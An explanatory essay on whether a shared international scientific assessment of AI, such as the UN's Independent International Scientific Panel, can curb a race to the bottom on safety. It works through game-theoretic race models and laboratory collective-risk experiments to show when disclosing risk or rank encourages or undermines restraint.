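# A Shared Scientific Baseline for International AI Governance and the Race to the Bottom

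## What is proposed, and what a race to the bottom means

International AI governance is the effort by states, companies and international bodies to agree on rules for building and using artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Many people working on it want governments to agree first on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, and to negotiate from that shared account, called a scientific baseline. The baseline would come from a scientific assessment, a structured review of existing research in which appointed experts report what researchers know, where they disagree and what nobody knows yet, but do not set rules.

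UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for a shared scientific baseline on 20 February 2026, at an event on the margins of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The General Assembly had just appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). According to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026), Guterres promised that the Panel would provide "a shared baseline of analysis" and help member states move from philosophical debate to technical coordination. Without a common baseline, he said, "fragmentation wins", and regions would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards, which would raise costs and reduce safety. *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two weeks later he told the Panel's first meeting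 that its work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts".

### How the proposal took shape

The idea goes back to 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. That year, Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body of technologists and academics to recommend how to govern AI safely (Lennon, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, 2026). In November, the British government hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a review of the research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

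In September 2024 the Advisory Body published its final report, which recommended a scientific panel under the UN. That month, member states also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that Guterres later named as one of the sources of the UN's mandate on AI. The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 by resolution 79/325, together with a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Star's *Call for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026) notes that the Panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A 2025 UN statement described the Panel as a "bridge" between research and policymaking that would report to the Dialogue each year.

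### Four jobs

A scientific baseline covers only assessment, which means finding out what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Speeches about a baseline often conflate assessment with setting standards, verification and enforcement, though the four jobs call for different institutions. Setting standards means deciding what developers must do about the capabilities and dangers that assessment identifies. Verification means checking that each party does what it agreed to do, and enforcement means penalizing parties that do not.

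*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates these jobs. It proposes a commission of experts, modelled on the IPCC, for the assessment. A separate organisation, with precedents in civil aviation and nuclear safeguards, would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Enforcement could work as it does in aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries without international certification. The paper also includes a grid that matches each function to the goals it would serve. Building consensus on risks is marked "yes" for safe development and use, but "no" for managing geopolitical risk. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips are marked "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. The paper thus favours a scientific commission but does not expect it to settle rivalry between states.

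The UN formally separates the job of supplying evidence from the job of setting direction. When the Dialogue first met, in July 2026, Guterres told delegates that the Panel would supply the evidence and that the Dialogue must now supply direction (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, 2026). He was less precise in the same speech when he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", by which he meant requirements that systems have to meet. Governments could accept the Panel's account of the science in full and still refuse all of these requirements.

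### What a race to the bottom is

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safeguards because it expects the others to do so, and all end up worse off than if everyone had kept their safeguards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how one could start among AI companies. One company moves money and time from safety testing into faster development. This raises its chance of coming first and lowers everyone else's, so the others cut their testing too. The companies finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but each has a more dangerous product.

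Ordinary competition can also hurt the competitors. In a price war, every seller would earn more if all of them kept prices up, but the law protects such competition because buyers gain from the lower prices. When companies compete by cutting safeguards, some of the harm falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. Companies can avoid this harm and still compete on research and products if they all keep to the same safeguards.

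Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they generally do not compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" in that industry to a level most people accept. Advocates of a common floor want the same for AI: a minimum of safety practice that binds all competitors, so that none gains by dropping below it. The analysis assumes that coming first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. In those cases, the pressure to cut corners is weaker.

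### Two games

Suppose companies A and B are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the most capable level. Each is about to release a model and can either keep its safeguards, which requires three months of testing, or cut them. The table shows A's payoff for each combination of choices under two sets of assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, and B's payoffs mirror A's.

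| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 3 | 3 |
| Cut | Keep | 4 | 2 |
| Keep | Cut | 0 | 0 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cutting its safeguards, whatever the other does. If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by keeping. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. The same is true for B, so both cut and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their safeguards.

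The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their places, while each is tempted to chase a hare. A does best to keep its safeguards if B keeps them (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to cut them if B does (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which both companies keep their safeguards or both cut them, and they reach the better one only if they trust each other enough.

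A's trust in B can be expressed as *p*, the probability A assigns to B keeping its safeguards. Askell and colleagues treat cooperation as rational when its expected payoff exceeds that of defecting. In the stag hunt this means 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the condition is 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which no value of *p* satisfies, so A would cut its safeguards even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

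Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; a state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less trust a state needs to hold back, and they infer that even verification that is far from perfect could be enough. They chose the payoffs themselves, so the argument depends on their case that a race would endanger the states that run it, through war, loss of control over the system, or the collapse of their own political order.

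The two columns of the table differ only in A's payoff for cutting alone, and a baseline could have a large effect on that number. A company that thinks an accident would hurt only outsiders may put the payoff at 4. If good evidence persuades it that an accident would also ruin the company, the payoff may drop to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues point out that some collective action problems arise from such mistaken beliefs and can be solved by correcting them. In a stag hunt, shared findings can also raise *p*, because each side learns about the danger and learns that the other side has accepted the same account of it. The authors suggest that common knowledge of a shared concern matters most between countries with different languages and cultural frames.

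If the payoff really is 4, though, an honest assessment will confirm it, and something else has to change it, such as fines, liability or a binding minimum standard. Companies that interact repeatedly can also punish one another for cutting corners, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. Very fast progress weakens this effect because it leaves fewer rounds in which to retaliate.

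### What makes an assessment usable

An assessment can shift beliefs in this way only if rival parties accept it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at how scientific information reached decision-makers in fields from American water management to El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that users judge it by three attributes:

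- Credibility is whether the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. People who cannot check the science themselves judge by proxy, from the experts and organisations involved.
- Salience is whether the information bears on choices the decision-maker actually faces, and arrives while those choices are open.
- Legitimacy is whether the process looks unbiased and fair, and takes account of the values and concerns of the different parties.

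Each audience judges all three for itself, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. A serious shortfall in any of them can make the whole effort fail. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that didn't much interest them. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few scientists from their regions.

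The usual remedies conflict. Officials who help to frame the questions make the answers more useful, but they can also make the science look political. Excluding them can make the science look more independent but the answers less useful. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, published in 2003, concluded that efforts to apply science succeed more often when they strengthen all three attributes together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that the UN Panel's success depends on the same balance.

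AI also poses a problem of timing, called the evidence dilemma. Early action has to rely on thin evidence, but waiting for firm evidence may mean acting too late. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that some dangers from advanced AI may call for international action before they materialise, and that little research on them existed. For comparison, they cited the IPCC's latest assessment, for which 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers. A panel that waits for that much research will be more credible, but it may report after the decisions it was meant to inform. If it reports early, opponents of its conclusions can point to gaps in the evidence, which Cash and colleagues describe as a standard way of attacking an assessment.

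### Two claims, and a doubt about each

The case for a scientific baseline is that shared scientific assessment makes cooperation between states more likely and can help stop competitors from undercutting one another on safety standards.

The strongest doubt about cooperation is that states may disagree over interests rather than facts. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it rates that outcome as no better than losing control. A government that puts its own survival first will go ahead. China could accept both figures without changing that decision, because the two states disagree over who ends up at whose mercy. Even states that want restraint may not achieve it. The political scientists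 Coe and Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare chiefly because inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) adds that fast progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis has made the consequences of inaction impossible to ignore.

The doubt is stronger for safety standards, because better knowledge may speed up a race. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and find that certainty encourages racing. When states are sure that the technology is within reach, the leader grows confident and the laggard desperate, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which both would rather pause. (The variable in their equations measures how surely a lead decides the winner,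 which is not quite the same as whether the technology is possible.) Yet the model also provides the best argument for a baseline. Pausing becomes the self-interested choice once the harm from losing control is great enough, and they stress that states act on the harm they perceive. A report on both capabilities and dangers could make states perceive greater harm, but it could also persuade a government that superintelligence is within reach.

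## Mathematical models of a race, and what shared knowledge does to it

The payoff table above allows only two choices, keep or cut, and treats the competitors as equals. Real competitors choose how much safety to give up, and one of them is usually ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. In its model, teams that know more about one another's abilities can end up taking more risk, which is awkward for advocates of a scientific baseline.

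### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. Only the team with the highest score builds its AI, which works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

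A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is large, differences in ability decide most races, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is small, a reckless team can beat a more able one, and as μ approaches zero, no team takes any precautions.

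### Why a close follower makes the leader unsafe

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning. If it chooses *s*, the follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. The follower would then win and get a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

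*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. The follower would get 0.3 by overtaking and 0.3 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.35 by staying behind, and the leader would lose the race.

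With the same lead and enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent. If the teams are tied, both choose zero safety and disaster is certain. In all these cases the follower raises the risk without building anything, because the possibility that it will overtake keeps the leader's safety down.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1. In the other case, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses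 a safety level proportional to it, *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap.

The table gives the risk of disaster that their formulas produce for some illustrative values.

| Teams | μ | Enmity *e* | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
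| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In the model, complete ignorance is always safest. The authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers can hardly return to that ignorance.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks. A weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the chance of a close runner-up shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters a lot. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and μ is small, private knowledge is more dangerous, so the abstract's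 claim that danger increases with what teams know about each other is too sweeping.

Extra teams raise the risk when capabilities are public or wholly unknown. When capabilities are private, extra teams can lower the risk slightly, as in the last two rows, because the winner of a large field is less likely to have low capability. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust to reduce enmity. They also suggest that teams might keep their knowledge secret when capability or enmity is high, though they acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

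### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter *m*, called decisiveness. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is here the mathematical constant. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 86 per cent if *m* is 6 and over 99 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version.

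Public knowledge may show states that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut safety drastically. This harmful effect weakens if luck plays a large part, because even states that are level then gain little from cutting corners. In the plotted example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

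They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed its own programme. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A credible disclosure might have prevented that race. With Sputnik, disclosure had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union openly demonstrated its satellite in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind, and the space race began. The authors add South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get one case for each combination of secrecy and gap. The four cases illustrate the model but cannot test it, because the authors hand-picked them.

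What an assessment publishes about the pace of progress can also affect how decisive the race seems. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they think progress will be quick and certain, and they warn that unfounded hype can therefore add to the danger. Roussel and colleagues use the same curve, with their uncertainty variable σ in place of 1/*m*, where *m* is decisiveness. This helps explain why certainty encourages racing in both models. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues could cite experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. If the route now looks shorter and clearer, *m* is higher, and publishing who is ahead is more dangerous than it was then.

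### When a close race is the safer one

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the version it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

If enmity is high and the trailing state has a chance of winning, it takes more risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. In the paper's analogy, a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by taking a short cut has more reason to cheat than runners who are level. A tie is then safer than a gap, the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win even by cutting corners, their result holds and the close race is more dangerous.

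The results differ largely because the models treat waiting differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that holds back has no later turn, so a tie drives both teams to the lowest level of safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that holds back can deploy a safer version later. A panel that wanted to publish only calming facts about who is ahead would have to know which kind of race it was describing and how hostile the competitors were.

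### Knowledge of risk and knowledge of rank

The results on information so far concern rank, meaning who is ahead and by how much. A baseline is also supposed to show how large the risk is. Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that every team knows that safety of *s* leaves a disaster risk of 1 − *s*, so no team can be mistaken about risk. The model can therefore show that revealing rank is dangerous, but it provides no argument against revealing the size of the risk.

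Their derivation can be extended to cover such mistakes. If the lead is again 0.3 and enmity 0.5, but both teams think corner-cutting is a fifth less dangerous than it is, they expect disaster with probability 0.8(1 − *s*). The follower then stays behind only if the leader's safety is 0.35 or less, and the true risk rises from 40 to 65 per cent. An assessment that corrected the mistake would return the risk to 40 per cent, even if it contained no new information about rank. If the teams had instead overestimated the danger by a fifth, the true risk would be 23 per cent, and the correction would raise it to 40 per cent.

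Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect when the technology itself becomes safer. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader can too. A modest safety improvement may therefore lead states to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. News that a system is safer than they feared could have the same effect.

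Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once either firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. "Pacing" means going no faster than safety research. In one of their examples safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the results depend on a single number that summarises the rate of disaster in a race:

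- Below 0.5, the firms race, and lasting restraint is not stable.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in a stag hunt.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

If an assessment led both firms to revise the number from 0.4 to 0.7, restraint would become possible, but they would still have to trust each other. If they revised it to 1.2, always racing would no longer be the best reply to a rival that always races.

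Companies may keep racing even when they know the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that all know the hazard exactly. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the chance only to about 54 per cent.

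Companies race in this model because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each wants the commercial prize for arriving early. Removing the prize before the other incentive closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent rather than 75, and is lower still if the prize is removed after the other incentive. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore indicate how strong the contest would have to be for well-informed companies to behave this way, but cannot establish that it is that strong.

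Other models reach similar conclusions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once a market is large enough, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) finds that developers remain reckless even when all of them fear being wiped out much more than they value winning. In such a race, a shared baseline would leave everyone better informed about the danger, but developers would go on creating it.

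### How a warning reveals both

When evidence of danger comes from one company's own system, it is hard to separate the risk from the company's position in the race. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is advanced, since dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. Readers learned about the hazard, and also that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws.

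In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and a rival gains from speeding up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 60 per cent. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from a chase, so they publish only 18 per cent of their findings, against 28 per cent for the others. Because they publish less often, a published warning lowers the rival's estimate to exactly 60 per cent, where it is indifferent, and it speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. It does so despite accepting that the hazard is real, because of what it infers about the laboratory's rank.

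Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival. With the channel, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings. Although the channel provides less protection than a public warning, the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold but remains small, rising from 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points. Even without the channel, public warnings make accidents less likely on balance if the laboratory's only reward for publishing is the protection they bring. Large outside rewards for publishing can reverse this, because they also provoke more chasing.

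### When knowing a rival's position helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. If competitors can respond, knowing each other's rank lets them enforce restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race permanently once the other stops. The threat is weaker when a firm can hide an internally developed model for some time before deploying it, because the firm has a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may survive only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, so strong agreement about risk could partly make up for poor monitoring.

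Bargaining may also depend on who is ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two states, so they need a fair idea of how large it is. Gan considers a more radical exchange, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real open releases come late and are incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

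### Which kind an assessment discloses

A review of published research mostly provides information about risk. Without comparing developers, it can report how AI systems fail, what help they give attackers and which safeguards work. Rivals who read the same papers already had any information it contains about who is ahead. In the mathematical models, the danger comes from new information about position, such as an unreleased system's test results or evidence that a country thought to be far behind has nearly caught up.

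A baseline is meant to cover capabilities as well as risks, and a table of test scores by company or country would rank the competitors. Experts could instead report what the most capable systems can do as a group, without naming the companies or countries. Leaving out names conceals less when only one company could have produced the result, and anonymous findings are less credible because outsiders cannot easily check them. Even without names, such a report also affects beliefs about how near and how certain the next advance is.

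The models support disclosing risk more consistently than disclosing each competitor's rank. A higher perceived risk generally favours restraint, but this supports an honest assessment only where governments and companies have underestimated the danger. The effect of disclosing rank depends on the size of the gap between competitors, how hostile they are to each other, and how much luck affects the outcome. This is a reason to leave detailed information about each competitor's position to verification under an agreement, where the parties can decide who sees it and what happens if someone breaks away.

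### How far the assumptions hold

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team wins and only its safety affects the risk. But several companies already sell advanced AI systems at the same time, so the losers' precautions matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues include the loser's safety in the overall risk. Both states then take fewer precautions and the risk rises, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. Firms can also race without a single prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no finish line and firms earn profits throughout, yet they still race when the danger is low.

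The assumption that teams know how safety trades off against speed is harder to defend. Every team in the original model loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety, and knows exactly how much risk that unit removes. No frontier developer has such a figure, and a scientific assessment would try to find it. Some later models let safety improve with time, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Fudenberg and Koh both take the rate of improvement as given. A report that persuaded governments to pay for more safety research could reduce the danger in a way that neither model includes.

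Who suffers the disaster also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), it hits only the unsafe developer, which loses what it has gained in the race. Good evidence about that kind of risk would give a company a selfish reason for caution. That reason is weaker when the evidence is about harm that falls on everyone, because the company bears only part of the loss.

Most of these models assume that competitors correctly work out their best responses to each other. People may not, and they can react to a rival more crudely than the models predict. For example, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

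## Laboratory experiments on cooperation when the danger is uncertain

In laboratory experiments, researchers pay participants according to their choices and can vary what participants know about a danger. Most of the relevant experiments were designed with climate change in mind. They test whether a group will make sacrifices to avoid a shared loss when nobody is sure how bad it would be or how close it is.

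### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version of this experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds they privately paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, then saw what the others had paid. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, the chance of losing all their remaining money was 90 per cent in ten groups, 50 per cent in another ten and 10 per cent in the last ten.

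Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20, while one who pays nothing in a failing group can expect to keep €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that, in this game, reaching the target is best for the group only if the risk is above one half.

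The groups at 10 per cent were therefore right, on average, to let the fund fail. Groups were more likely to cooperate when they knew the danger was high, but half of those at 90 per cent still failed. These five groups gave up money that all their members could have kept, although most missed the target only narrowly.

### Uncertainty about the loss and about the threshold

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied whether players knew this threshold and the size of the loss for missing it. Their 400 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game. In the first version, a group had to contribute 150 poker chips, and every member lost €15 if it fell short. In the second, the loss was a random amount between €10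 and €20. In the third, the loss was fixed but the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. The fourth combined the two uncertainties. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

Uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not. When players knew the threshold, groups contributed 151 chips on average and eight out of ten avoided the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the average fell to 77. Nine of those ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance of avoiding it.

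### One round in numbers

The payoffs explain the difference. Each player has €11 to spend and can buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip that anyone contributes earns every player €0.05, and all players lose €15 if the group misses the threshold. (A separate €20 per player covers any losses.)

When the threshold is known, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to contribute if the others do and to keep her chips if they don't. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone contributes 15 chips. Each player spends €6, keeps €5 and receives €7.50 from the group's chips, for a total of €12.50. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1, but the group falls one chip short and she ends up with −€1.55. If she contributes fewer than 15 chips, the best she can do is contribute nothing, which leaves her with €2.75. If nobody else contributes,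 her 20 chips cannot reach the threshold, so she keeps them and everyone ends up with −€4.

If the threshold instead lies somewhere between 100 and 200, all ten players must contribute all 20 of their chips to be safe, which leaves each with €10. That is still far better than −€4. But a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05 of shared return. She also raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average, so she gains €0.80 overall. If she holds back all ten expensive chips, her expected payoff rises from €10 to €18.

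Every other player can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, the group contributes 100 chips, the loss is certain and each player gets nothing. Then even the cheap chips are not worth buying, because each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. Each player ends up with −€4, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How narrow the range has to be

Holding back an expensive chip saves a player €0.95 after the lost return, but adds an expected loss of €15 divided by the width of the range. These amounts are equal when the range is 15.8 chips wide. Cooperation can therefore hold in a narrower range, where contributing is worthwhile if the others contribute, but in a wider range a player does better by holding back.

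*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by adding three intermediate ranges to two versions of the 2012 game. The table covers all 500 students, with ten groups in each row.

| Threshold (chips) | Average target proposed | Average group contribution | Players who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided the loss |
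|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 152 | 151 | 98% | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 154 | 80% | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 117 | 55% | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 113 | 46% | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 18% | 0 for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, at the dividing line given by the formula. Reducing the uncertainty from 20 chips to 10 made a large difference, but reducing it from 100 to 20 saved no group. Contributions rose from 77 chips to 117 over that wider span, but the extra chips gave no protection because every group stayed below the bottom of its range. Such partial efforts would be worth more if harm grew steadily instead of striking at a threshold.

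Players' proposals and pledges were a poor guide to their contributions. As the range widened, players proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, yet contributed less. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that this was because, when the range was wide, they mostly used proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute.

In real negotiations, better evidence usually arrives after years of uncertainty, when habits have already formed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such late evidence with 240 people in Milinski's ten-round format. In three of the four versions, groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108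 and $132. The narrower range encouraged cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, while the wider range did not help.

Even that narrower range was three times as wide, relative to its midpoint, as Barrett and Dannenberg's successful one, so the dividing line in their game is not universal. Hurlstone and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that people contribute more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. A vague warning may therefore be better than no warning, even if it does not prompt enough action.

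### What would count as a threshold for AI

For AI, the equivalent threshold would be a level of capability, or of missing safeguards, beyond which a disaster that hurts everyone becomes likely. Scientists cannot yet locate this threshold, or even show that there is a single one. They also lack a range with known odds at every point, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players had. If a scientific baseline reduced expert disagreement but still left it large, governments might behave much as before.

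Under the formula, cooperation can withstand wider uncertainty if the loss is larger or safeguards are cheaper. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, players could sustain cooperation over a range of up to 31.6 chips, which would include the fourth row of the table. If expensive chips cost €0.80 instead of €1, the limit would be 20 chips, which would include the third row. An assessment might therefore also encourage restraint, even while the threshold remains uncertain, by providing evidence that an AI disaster would be worse, or a safeguard cheaper, than governments think. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test these changes. Where uncertainty stays large, they recommend enforcement, such as trade restrictions against countries that do not cooperate.

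Applying these results to AI takes care. The participants were mostly students and played for about €10 to €40. The experimenter also gave them the facts, so the experiments cannot show whether rival governments would believe an expert panel.

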